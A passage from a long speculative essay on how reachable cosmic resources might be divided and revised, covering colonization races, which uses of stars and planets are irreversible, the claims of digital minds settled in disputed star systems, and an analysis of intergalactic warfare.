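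where x is the length of a hop, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the maximum, N equals A. However much a colony grows, on average only one of its seeds founds another colony, and the rest of what it spent on launching is lost.

The leading edge therefore fills up with colonists who leave early, fly fast and build very tough seeds. Hanson calculates that if the danger is the same at every point of the flight, a million seeds that are twice as tough do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. This can happen even if none of the colonists likes living this way, because those who would rather build something lasting fall behind. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson says that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

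A recallable probe is at a disadvantage in a race because it lingers if it waits for permission and does not replicate if it is ordered to stop. If half the colonists pause for a century while an authority reviews the division, the other half can take the stars the first half were heading for. The race also leaves less time for recall because it favors faster probes, and raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light cuts every recall deadline by about nine-tenths. Recall can work in a race only if every launcher accepts it or somebody can stop those who refuse, perhaps by putting a nightwatchman on every probe.

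Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of short hops. The probes they propose fly straight from home to their target galaxies, so the probes' values have little opportunity to drift, and they think central control would be easier. This is a good answer to the worry that obedient probes would gradually evolve into disobedient ones, but it does not help if a rival builds disobedient probes from the start.

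Probes might not keep making long hops either. The online essay *Relativistic Colonization* argues that probes could gather matter and multiply during the flight, then arrive all over a galaxy at once. They could overtake inert probes that had launched thousands of years earlier and were still spreading out from where they landed. That would bring back the many generations that Hanson's argument depends on. A commenter doubts that the extra speed would be worth it, since a probe must use a great deal of energy to accelerate the matter it collects to its own speed.

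### How much would a race waste?

*Relativistic Colonization* raises the concern that racing colonists would burn most of the reachable universe's resources as rocket fuel. In Hanson's model, colonists use what supports rapid growth and then move on, leaving a great deal of starlight and matter behind. He compares the race to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Slower colonists might come for the remaining resources later.

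Sandberg doubts that launching probes faster would use up much of the available resources. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than 1%, though in a race, arriving slightly earlier can decide who gets a star. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Sandberg finds that even at a speed so high that ordinary background light starts turning into particles in front of the probe, the launchers would need to harvest a region 464 times as wide as they would for 87% of the speed of light, with 100 million times as much matter. One solar system has enough resources for the slower launch, so the faster one would need at most about 100 million solar systems' worth, and the reachable universe has about 10 billion trillion stars.

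Rivals might also see that racing is pointless. If two groups start from the same place and can observe each other, Sandberg expects the richer one to reach every target first because it can send faster probes. The poorer group's best chance is to launch early and in secret, which would also leave less time for a recall.

Sandberg allows for two situations in which a race could consume almost any amount of energy. On a very dusty route, the number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with distance. And once everyone has reached the practical speed limit, each extra probe adds another chance of winning, so rivals might keep launching more. Forethought calls the likely waste "pretty unclear", partly because nobody knows whether colonists could quickly harvest most of a star's energy.

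Whether probes can be recalled probably depends more on politics than on technology. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Although Sandberg has doubts about wasted fuel, he does not think every form of settlement would be safe. He warns that if groups lose contact before agreeing on decent rules, conflict could push them into using their resources early. If the disputed argument for waiting until the universe cools is right, the same resources might achieve up to 10^30 times as much in the far future.

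## Which uses of stars and matter cannot be undone?

Even if a revising authority reaches a galaxy in time, the holder may have already used part of it. A holder who has turned a planet into solar collectors can still hand over the planet's atoms. But burning a star's hydrogen leaves only helium, and the energy released escapes the galaxy as faint heat.

| Use | Example | Can a later owner undo it? |
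|---|---|---|
| Spending free energy | Fusing hydrogen | Only by spending more free energy elsewhere |
| Rearranging matter | Turning a planet into solar collectors | Yes, with energy and time |
| Scattering matter | Firing rocket exhaust into space | Partly, and often at a prohibitive cost |
| Dropping matter into a black hole | Feeding a dead star to one for energy | No, though some energy remains available |

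### Spent fuel and dismantled planets

In the Sun's core, four hydrogen nuclei fuse into one helium nucleus that weighs about 0.7% less than they did. The missing mass leaves as energy, mostly light. Turning the helium back into hydrogen would take at least as much energy as the fusion released.

That energy still exists, but nobody can use it twice. Sunlight can do work because the Sun's surface, at almost 5,800 kelvin (K), is much hotter than its surroundings. A machine at room temperature could in principle turn about 95% of the light's energy into work. Afterwards all of it ends up as room-temperature heat, which can drive another machine only by flowing to somewhere colder. Once it has cooled to the temperature of the cosmic background, 2.7 K, there is almost nowhere colder for it to go. Recovering the hydrogen would require fusing even more hydrogen elsewhere. The helium is still usable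 as fuel, though fusing it into carbon releases only about a tenth as much energy per kilogram as fusing hydrogen.

Dismantling a planet is much easier to undo. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for launching probes begins by taking Mercury apart. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, compared with 63 for Earth (Harry 2026, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*). The energy needed per kilogram falls as the planet shrinks, so dismantling all of Mercury would take about 70 minutes of the Sun's output, and dismantling Earth about a week. To rebuild Mercury, the holder would have to collect the pieces and bring them back to the right orbit. Gravity would then pull them together, releasing enough heat to melt the rock unless the builders lowered the pieces gently.

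A rebuilt Mercury would have the original's mass and orbit but none of its craters or geological record. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews proposals to leave other worlds as untouched as possible, on the model of the Antarctic Treaty and the US Wilderness Act. Supporters of these proposals would regard the rebuilt planet as a replica. Whether dismantling a planet counts as reversible therefore depends on whether the later owner wants the planet's metal or its original landscape.

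Scattered matter still exists, but fetching it can use up most of it. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) imagine colonists who travel outwards at the speed of light and send everything they find back to one supercluster, a large grouping of galaxies. Only 7.7% of the mass within reach would arrive, because the colonists would have to burn the rest to overcome cosmic expansion. Even that figure assumes that they can burn dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of a galaxy's mass. Preventing matter from scattering can also take a lot of material. A civilisation could in theory stop gas from leaking out of a galaxy like the Milky Way by wrapping the galaxy in a graphene balloon, but the balloon would weigh 1.8 million times as much as the Sun and save only about ten times its own mass in gas.

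Matter that falls into a black hole never comes out as matter. The heaviest stars collapse into black holes when they die, and Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the material that goes into stars is currently lost this way. A black hole can still supply energy, because matter heats up as it spirals in. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a civilisation could live on this energy long after the stars had burned out. But if a revision awarded someone a thousand planets' worth of metal that the previous holder had already dropped into a black hole, the new owner would get a source of energy but no metal to build with.

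### A star left alone still burns

Stars use up their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light, so an authority that forbade everyone to touch them until people had settled their disagreements would still lose some of that fuel. Sandberg and colleagues' figures for a Sun-like star imply that the Sun turns about 4.3 million tonnes of mass into energy every second, which requires fusing about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen. In Harry's simulation, the Sun continues to fuse hydrogen in its core, the stage called the main sequence, for another 4.7 billion years. Earth becomes too hot for life in about 1 billion years.

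In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates how many possible human lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion possible lives. If people lived as computer simulations instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second, assuming that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a mind needs 10^17.

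Although delay wastes starlight and puts some galaxies out of reach, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The same reasoning applies to a debate over the division. A century is about one part in 47 million of the Sun's remaining time on the main sequence. If the Sun is typical, a century of debate would have to improve the outcome by about one part in 24 million to make up for both the wasted starlight and the galaxies lost to expansion.

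Not everyone would accept that exchange, because Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting it as a loss when possible future people never live, and on giving little extra weight to benefits that come sooner. He notes that someone who cares mainly about people already alive has a stronger reason to hurry, since those people could die before they benefit.

Collecting a star's light doesn't make the star burn any faster. A temporary holder could therefore run a civilisation on starlight and hand over the star in the condition it would have reached anyway. Saving the light for the next owner would be much harder. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, a paper on how astronomers might detect very cold alien computers, points out that no store could absorb a star's whole output indefinitely. Rules for a provisional allocation could reasonably let holders keep the starlight, as a tenant keeps the yearly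 crop from a rented field, and restrict only what they do with the star's gas and the planets. But holders might still use the light for something irreversible, such as creating minds.

### Removing gas to save fuel

A lighter star burns more slowly because its core is under less pressure. Since the 1980s a few scientists have suggested removing gas from the Sun, for instance by heating a patch of its surface with concentrated sunlight until the gas escapes. Most of them propose this process, which they call star lifting, as a way to keep Earth habitable, but it would also save fuel for a later owner.

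Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculate that a civilisation would have to remove about 2 × 10^19 kg of gas from the Sun each year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, to keep the sunlight on Earth constant. If the gas stayed in a close orbit around the Sun, the Sun's main sequence would last about 10 billion years longer. If the gas left the Solar System, the Sun's weaker gravity would let Earth drift outwards, so the civilisation would remove less gas and the main sequence would last about 6 billion years longer. Removing the gas would take between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's energy output, depending on the method.

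Harry simulated the Sun directly, removing two and a half times as much gas each year, and found that its main sequence lasted only 0.4 billion years longer. The difference probably comes mostly from how the core is modeled. Scoggins and Kipping treat the Sun at each stage as an ordinary star of its new, lower mass, although they acknowledge that its core would hold more heavy elements than such a star's. Harry's simulation follows the Sun's actual core, which has already used up much of its hydrogen.

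Even by Harry's figures, star lifting would save a great deal of fuel. The simulation removes 13% of the Sun's mass, and that gas would contain about as much hydrogen as the Sun fuses in its entire main sequence. Someone would have to store the gas, for example in orbit, so that a later owner could use it, because gas blown out of the Solar System is scattered.

Star lifting is too slow to help with a review in the next few thousand years. Scoggins and Kipping also consider removing gas ten times as fast, which would use up to a third of the Sun's energy output. This could eventually turn the Sun into a red dwarf, a small, dim star that mixes its gas thoroughly and so can burn nearly all its hydrogen over trillions of years. But that would require removing about nine-tenths of the Sun's mass, which would take 9 billion years even at this faster rate.

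Stopping stars from burning may not be worth the effort. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a Sun-like star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into energy over its lifetime. If future engineers can convert matter into energy much more completely, perhaps with black holes, nearly all of the star's value as an energy source will remain after it burns out.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković base their case for saving energy until the universe cools on Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release:

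E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its calculations backwards to clear its memory, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. If the temperature halves, the same energy can erase twice as many bits.

Expansion is cooling the cosmic background, which will fall from 2.7 K to about 10^-30 K in 1.4 trillion years. Waiting until then could increase the computation possible per unit of energy by a factor of 10^30. The energy in Earth's mass alone would then support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we may see no aliens because they are asleep until the universe gets colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

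The gain would probably be smaller in practice. According to calculations in the paper, quantum effects cause more memory errors than heat does below about 10^-8 K, and the paper describes a computer at that temperature as more realistic than a colder one. The cosmic background will be that cold in about 270 billion years. A joule would still power a few hundred million times as much computation then as it does today.

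Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this argument counts the wrong resource. Erasing a random bit removes some disorder, or entropy, from the computer's memory, and that entropy has to go somewhere. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the cosmic background. But suppose a civilisation owns a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold rock, until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

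N = (S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the rocks' entropy now and S_max is their entropy once their temperatures match, both measured in units of k. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula. What the civilisation spends is the gap between S and S_max, called negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error today or in a trillion years. In a blog post, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson says that it can be used at any time "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

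On this account, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. The matter is then lukewarm, and the sky around it is still cooling. An owner who kept drawing power as the sky cooled would gain almost no further erasures, because a small temperature difference yields very few. An owner who waited for the sky to reach its final temperature would gain erasures roughly in inverse proportion to that temperature. Bennett and colleagues doubt that even this gain would survive in a more realistic model of the universe.

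Their reply seems right about today's universe, where cold space surrounds hot stars. Both sides use simple models, and Bennett and colleagues admit that neither argument may hold if the cosmic background can absorb only a limited amount of entropy.

A computer can also get some of the benefit of cold computing without waiting, by moving away from its star. Garrett calculates that a computer near the theoretical limit could do 30 times as many erasures per joule at 10 K as at room temperature. Surroundings cool to 12 K at about 550 times Earth's distance from the Sun. But a colder computer needs a larger radiator, because cold surfaces shed heat slowly. Getting rid of one watt takes about 11 square metres of radiator at 30 K and 425 at 12 K.

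So the promise of 10^30 times as much computation is a poor reason to freeze a division. A computer still wastes less on each operation when it runs more slowly, but Hanson thinks slow computers should start as soon as possible. Waiting also does little harm if the resource lasts. A cold planet loses very little in a million years, so a holder who leaves it alone passes on nearly all of its value. The best argument for delay is still that nobody knows yet which values are right.

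Stars and other hot objects run down over time, which complicates any plan to wait. A commenter on *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a forum post about the paper, notes that the losses from burning stars are astronomical even if they are tiny beside a factor of 10^30. The commenter expects civilisations to spread and re-engineer stars to prevent these losses. Bennett and colleagues likewise find that a cooling universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as it can. Both arguments favour occupying territory early and using its resources slowly, which would preserve the resources but leave them under the control of whoever arrived first.

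### One eighth of the Solar System

A limit on use could preserve some resources for later owners without a complete ban. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose letting people develop one eighth of the Solar System and setting aside the rest. That would still leave a lot to use, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is over a million times Earth's estimated iron reserves.

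They chose such a low limit because people are bad at judging exponential growth. If the total amount used grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles every

ln 2 / ln 1.035 ≈ 20 years

Elvis and Milligan estimate that, at this growth rate, it would take about 400 years to use one eighth of the Solar System's resources. Because the total used would double every 20 years, the remaining seven-eighths would be used up in another 60 years.

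A larger supply would not delay this for long. By Harry's figures, the Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has about 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Including it in the supply would add only about 115 years at 3.5% growth.

The time between one eighth and everything depends only on the growth rate:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | From one eighth to everything |
|---|---|---|
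| 2% | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 22 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3 years |

Published scenarios make the last row more plausible. Harry assumes that self-replicating construction drones could double in number every year, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, robots take Mercury apart in 31 years. If use doubled every year, it could grow from a millionth of the Solar System to all of it within a single 20-year term of the kind MacAskill proposes, leaving nothing to protect by the agreed review date.

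Reviews should therefore start when use reaches a set share of the total, whatever the date. If a review begins when a share s is in use, takes R years to produce an enforceable order, and use doubles every D years in the meantime, the share still untouched at the end is

1 − s × 2^(R/D)

Suppose a review starts when one eighth of the Solar System has been used, and takes 20 years. If use grows 3.5% a year, three-quarters of the Solar System is still untouched when the review ends and its order takes effect. If use doubles every year, everything is gone 17 years before the review ends. At that rate, even a 10-year review would have to begin when use reached one part in 2,048 to leave half the Solar System untouched. The authority could instead halt growth during the review, but holders might resist.

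Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* reports that the proposed one-eighth limit is meant to leave room for trade-offs. Settlers on Mars who outgrew their eighth of the planet, for example, might agree to protect more of the asteroid belt in return. Such a trade could keep the total amount of untouched matter the same, but someone who valued a particular Martian canyon would still lose it. A limit meant to keep a division revisable would also need to count reversible and irreversible uses differently, because a later owner could reuse a tonne of iron from a solar collector but not a tonne of hydrogen burned in a reactor.

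Exponential growth cannot continue between the stars, because settlers cannot spread faster than light. If they expand at a steady speed in every direction, the volume they hold grows with the cube of the time. They would hold one eighth of any sphere centred on their home when they were halfway to its edge, and filling the rest would take as long again. If the sphere had a radius of 1,000 light years, a review that began at the halfway point would have at least 500 years before the settlers reached the edge, but orders from the centre could take up to 1,000 years to reach them.

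## What changes once a territory has inhabitants?

The disputes discussed so far have been over stars, gas and rock. A holder could also use a region to create people, and nobody could reverse that without ending their lives. An authority revising the division would then have to weigh the inhabitants' interests as well as the competing claims to the region.

Once people live in a territory, its holders have an argument against revising the division. The inhabitants have moral claims, and taking the territory away would displace, impoverish or kill them. So a revision that would have been just while the territory was empty may now be unjust.

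Suppose the first division gives a star system to group A, but a founder from group B, which has different values, sends a probe there anyway. By the time group A finds out, a billion digital minds live there, such as conscious AIs or detailed emulations of human brains. These minds had no say in where they were created, even though the founder had no right to settle there.

### What are the inhabitants owed?

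Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that machines with experiences, desires and the ability to reason could matter morally in their own right. They propose the principle that two beings who function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If that is right, each of the billion minds matters as much as a similar mind that A might have created lawfully, despite the founder's theft.

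The authority may be unable to tell whether the machines are conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious or gives it moral status. The founder would have strong reasons to insist that the machines are people, and A to deny it. If the authority wrongly believed A, it could permit a billion killings.

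A billion digital minds need very little of a star system, even if they are all people. By Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste*, they would use one part in 10^16 of what the star can support. For a star like the Sun, that is about 40 billion watts, roughly the output of 40 large nuclear reactors. A could take over almost everything else in the system without forcing any of the minds to run more slowly.

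That changes if the population keeps growing. It would reach the star's limit after 53 doublings, which would take about 2,700 years if it doubled every 50 years, but only 53 years if it doubled every year. Shulman and Bostrom think copying could compress centuries of population growth into a fraction of a human lifetime. Even a fixed population can use more power, because a digital mind with better hardware can run faster and might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Delaying a revision might therefore increase the inhabitants' losses from almost nothing to nearly everything.

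### When events overtake an injustice

If the minds have filled the system, A can still say that it was entitled to the system first. The best-known reply comes from a debate about colonised land. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), and again in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), that a situation that began unjustly can become just if circumstances change enough.

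Waldron imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group greedily forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole while refusing to share its own. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole nearby. The intruders now need the water to live, so justice requires the owners to share it with them. In another version, the intruders could have reached a different waterhole had they stayed at home, so they are stranded only because of their own wrongdoing. But the journey there would now kill their infant children, who have done nothing wrong. The billion minds are in much the same position as the children.

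Waldron developed the idea for New Zealand, where the British acquired a great deal of Maori land unjustly. The population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and no other country would take the settlers' millions of descendants. Waldron thinks these descendants may owe apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but that justice no longer requires returning the land to its original owners.

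The passage of time alone would not have given the billion minds a claim to stay. Waldron contrasts New Zealand with the Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, whose residents live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back. If the test is whether residents have somewhere else to go, the minds could stay if every computer within reach belonged to someone else, but their case would be much weaker if B had room for them at another star. Their claim could also be temporary, since Waldron says the owners must share with stranded intruders at least until they can move. A could then recover the system by building the minds a home elsewhere.

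The same reasoning can weaken the claims of lawful holders. In Waldron's first waterhole case, the owners of the last working waterhole must share it even though nobody has done anything wrong. Likewise, if a thousand galaxies were fairly allocated to a value system and left empty, some might have to go to people in desperate need.

How much the arrival of inhabitants changes depends on which circumstances matter morally. Waldron acknowledged this in his 1992 article, which Christie quotes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*: "Everything depends on which circumstances are taken to be morally significant". People who disagree about what is good will probably disagree about this too. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible may think that a billion happy inhabitants settle the matter, while someone who believes in historical title may think they change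 very little.

### A right to stay without a right to own

The political theorist Anna Stilz gives a different reason to protect inhabitants. In Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), she defends a right to live permanently in a place, use it for social, cultural and economic life, and not be removed from it. She bases this right on what she calls located life plans, meaning the jobs, friendships, religious practices and other commitments people have built around a place. Children and homeless people have the right even if they own nothing.

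On this view, the billion minds could have a right to stay even though their founder never had a right to the star system. A's members have never lived there, so they have no occupancy right. But an occupancy right is much narrower than ownership. Stilz says it need not include income from the land, control of its natural resources or a power to keep others out in all circumstances. The right would protect the inhabitants' homes while leaving intact A's claim to most of the star's energy.

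It may not even tie them to that star. If the minds live in a simulated city, their friends, jobs and temples are in the simulation, and the whole city could move to computers elsewhere. Stilz gives special weight to practices that people can carry on in only one place, such as the Taos Pueblo people's worship at Blue Lake in New Mexico. She gives much less weight to a people's identification with a place where most of them do not live, such as many Serbs' feeling for Kosovo.

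A founder could exploit this by designing a billion minds whose religion required them to worship at the stolen star. Their devotion would be sincere, so it is hard to see how Stilz's test could exclude it. Waldron also thinks an attachment can matter when leaders have deliberately kept it alive. One response is to restrict what founders may design. Bostrom and Shulman say we should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with everyone else's.

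Stilz treats settlers differently from their descendants. Settlers who knew, or should have known, that they were violating other people's rights have a duty to leave. Settlers who came under duress or in ignorance often have the same duty, if they can reasonably leave. Their innocent descendants usually don't. Human settlers eventually die, but a digital settler with a duty to leave could live indefinitely and would still have that duty a million years later.

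The billion inhabitants might also be copies of the founder. If the founder made them after deciding to take the system, each would remember making that decision. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share responsibility, much as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago. These copies seem more like settlers than children born in the settlement. Minds the founder designed from scratch would have a much better claim to innocence.

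### Does this reward the founder?

An obvious objection to Waldron's thesis is that it encourages thieves to fill stolen territory with innocent people as fast as possible. Waldron replies that his thesis never excuses the theft. He argues that people should stop an injustice while it is happening and reverse it as soon as they can, especially if it might become irreversible. But once circumstances have changed, he opposes wronging the present inhabitants to deter future thieves, which he compares to hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals.

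I find that persuasive about the inhabitants, but it assumes that somebody is close enough to stop the theft.

If a star is 50,000 light years away, a population there that doubled every year would fill the system long before an order from Earth could arrive.

The authority could instead make B give A an equally good star system from its other holdings and let the billion inhabitants stay where they are. This would deter a founder who wanted territory or wealth. It would work less well against a founder who wants as many happy minds as possible to exist, because the theft has already added a billion of them. To deter that founder, the penalty would have to reduce the number of minds B could create elsewhere by more than the number it gained from the theft. If B has no other holdings, the authority can't impose this penalty.

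### What could the authority still change?

Four remedies would leave the inhabitants alive and still give A something:

| Remedy | What the inhabitants keep | What A gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the unused part | Their computers and power supply | Almost the whole system, if the order comes early | Little is left once the population has filled the system |
| Limits on further growth | Everything they use now | An unused part that stops shrinking | Someone must restrict copying and reproduction |
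| Shared rule | Their homes and a say in government | A say over the whole system | Either side could copy itself to win votes |
| Relocation | Their lives and, ideally, their community | The whole system | They need computers elsewhere and may refuse to go |

Transferring the unused part looks best while the population is small. Even if the authority let the billion minds use a million times as much power as they use now, A would still get all but one part in ten billion of the star's output. But the transfer would have to include a limit on growth, or the inhabitants would eventually need A's part as well.

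Shared rule suits a star system that is already full. Stilz says that when two groups' ways of life compete for the same land, both must make concessions so that each can keep the core of its culture. Such a compromise is harder if one side wants to preserve the planets and the other wants to turn them into computers.

Relocation could be much gentler for digital minds than for humans. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind between computers can give it what it wants from survival, and need not be wrong if the mind consents. A community could travel 10 light years as a radio signal and experience no delay. But if some inhabitants believed the transfer would kill them and replace them with copies, forcing them to go would be very hard to justify.

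### Copying minds to gain a larger share

If the authority divided territory equally per person, members of a value system could gain territory by creating more people who share their values. Suppose value systems A and B each start with a billion members and half of a galaxy. If B's population doubles seven times while A's stays the same, B would have 128 of every 129 people and so get about 99% of the galaxy. A's members could respond by copying themselves, and both sides would then spend resources creating minds that perhaps neither would otherwise have wanted.

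Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for votes and welfare payments. In a democracy, digital minds could quickly become a huge majority and take control of taxes and property law. If every mind received an equal basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money by need could favour digital minds even more, because the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year.

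The online critique *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper conflates two ways digital minds' claims could outweigh a human's. One mind could have a stronger claim because it gets more wellbeing from the same resources, or many minds could outweigh a human together even though none of them has a stronger claim individually. Copying a mind produces only the second effect. An authority that compared claims one person at a time, and helped whoever had most to lose, would therefore have less reason to favour the side with more copies. But most voting systems and many theories of justice give larger groups more weight.

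Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could reproduce this fast, for example by pouring garden waste into a machine that made a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs or by handing out a fixed number of permits. People who copied themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies have the same moral status as anyone else.

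A bond seems especially useful when an allocation is provisional. If B had to support every new mind from the share it already held, making copies would not entitle B to any of A's territory. B could still have a very large population, but each member would have less.

Vote-sharing is harder to apply over long periods. B could get around it by designing new minds that agreed with B without being copies of anyone. After a thousand years, a million descendants of one person might also have nothing in common except the vote they share. If the rule still counted them as one person, it would prevent vote-packing by making the political shares set by the first division permanent.

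### Would the inhabitants change the division themselves?

If the inhabitants came to want a revision, no authority would need to force it. They might conclude that A was right, or sell the system to A because they wanted something else more.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives reasons to doubt that the inhabitants' values would change. People will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their biological children too. A dictator would not need to watch or threaten citizens designed to be loyal. Even without a dictator, people might build the moral views of their own time into every later generation. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, designing the next generation to agree with the current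 one could stop it.

Inhabitants might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who makes their faith immune to evidence, or a community that pressures its members to do so to prove their loyalty. Such a change can persist because someone who has chosen to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, won't want to reverse the choice.

The opposing view is that settlers' values would drift anyway, as the values of religions and political movements have. A settlement might last for millions of years and face questions its founder never considered. Its members could also disagree about how to apply the founder's principles. Unless somebody fixed every mind's values in advance, some of those disagreements would probably lead to new beliefs.

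How long values last depends heavily on how accurately each generation passes them on. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a one in a thousand chance of abandoning the founder's values. The values would then have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 generations and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. If checks against a stored original cut the risk to one in a billion per generation, the values would almost certainly survive all 10,000.

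Drifting values could also settle permanently, like MacAskill's roulette ball. A community can decide to fix its values at any time, but once it has, it may never reopen the question. If 1% of the communities still open fixed their values each century, and none ever reversed the decision, 63% would have done so after 10,000 years. That result depends on the technology for fixing values working perfectly and on people wanting to use it, and many founders might prefer to leave their descendants free to think.

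Founders could also design minds to accept a later revision. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds that would support an agreement protecting humans, and the same method could produce settlers who were willing to move if a review went against them. They think designing a digital mind's preferences may be easier to defend than engineering a child's desires, partly because a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. But in their later proposals they warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard.

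Drift would not necessarily help A, since the inhabitants could come to hold values that neither A nor B would endorse. Trade could help if the two sides wanted different things. For example, A might offer the inhabitants a smaller star that would burn longer. But A would be giving up resources for a system that it should have received in the first division, and a value system that got too little in that division would have less to offer. If the inhabitants came to share A's values instead, they could keep the star system and use it much as A would have.

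## Can settled territory be taken back by force?

If the inhabitants of a star system keep their founder's values and refuse every trade, an authority could take the system back only by force. Whether force would work depends on the balance between attack and defence. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) measures that balance by the chance that a determined attacker could conquer a target with comparable resources, and by how far the attacker's resources must exceed the target's for a given chance of success.

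Take value systems A and B again, with 50 units each, and suppose B refuses to hand over the 30 it owes. A needs two allies of its own size if conquest requires three times the defender's resources, and nine if it requires ten times.

Both measures concern taking and holding territory, which is harder than destroying it. Destroying B's galaxies would not give A the 30 units, although threatening to destroy them might.

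### A war with Andromeda

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge worked out how a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda might go, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold the analysis in a 2026 video. In his scenario, each side can use all the energy and matter in its galaxy, the two are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge finds three kinds of weapon that could matter.

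Lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. Collectors around many stars could fire at the same point, and Millidge puts the combined beam at about 10^35 watts. That could tear Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge and Wiblin both say microseconds, but the figures they quote give milliseconds.)

The beam would be hard to aim, because an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict where stars will be, but a habitat that has changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be anywhere within 17 light years of its predicted position. A beam wide enough to cover that area would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth. A cautious defender would therefore take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions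 of habitats that change course at random, and Millidge argues that attacking such a civilisation would be largely ineffective.

Projectiles at close to the speed of light can hit moving habitats, because they can detect targets and steer as they approach. But they are slower than light, so defenders may see them coming. The longest possible warning, which follows the same formula as the deadline for recalling a probe, is about 280,000 years for a projectile from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light. The attacker might hide the launch among its other industrial activity, but the projectile would glow as it ran into gas and dust around the defenders' galaxy. Defenders who first noticed it there could still have decades or centuries to respond. They could make it miss by blinding its sensors and pushing it slightly sideways, without having to destroy it.

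Of the three, only invasion ships could take territory, and Millidge considers them the weakest. To slow down, they have to fire their exhaust towards the defenders for perhaps thousands of years. They also have to carry the fuel for this, which made up nearly all the weight of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe, and that design assumes it won't be attacked. An invader would have to build an industry from scratch while the defender's factories were already running. Millidge thinks an attacker would invade only after a very long bombardment, by slipping self-replicating probes into the wreckage.

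Millidge concludes that conquering a well-defended galaxy would take more resources than the galaxy is worth. An attack could still make sense if the defender has not prepared or if the attacker cares about more than gaining resources. An authority trying to revise the division might have such a motive if it thought that letting one holder default would encourage others to do the same.

An authority attacking from another galaxy would have trouble accepting a surrender. If a holder in Andromeda surrendered at the first strike, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach an authority in the Milky Way. Projectiles already launched by then would keep arriving for another 2.8 million years. The authority could design projectiles to abort their attack on receiving a surrender signal, but then the holder could send the signal and keep fighting.

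### Weak points in the analysis

An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that laser beams spread out. The radius of the spot where a beam lands is

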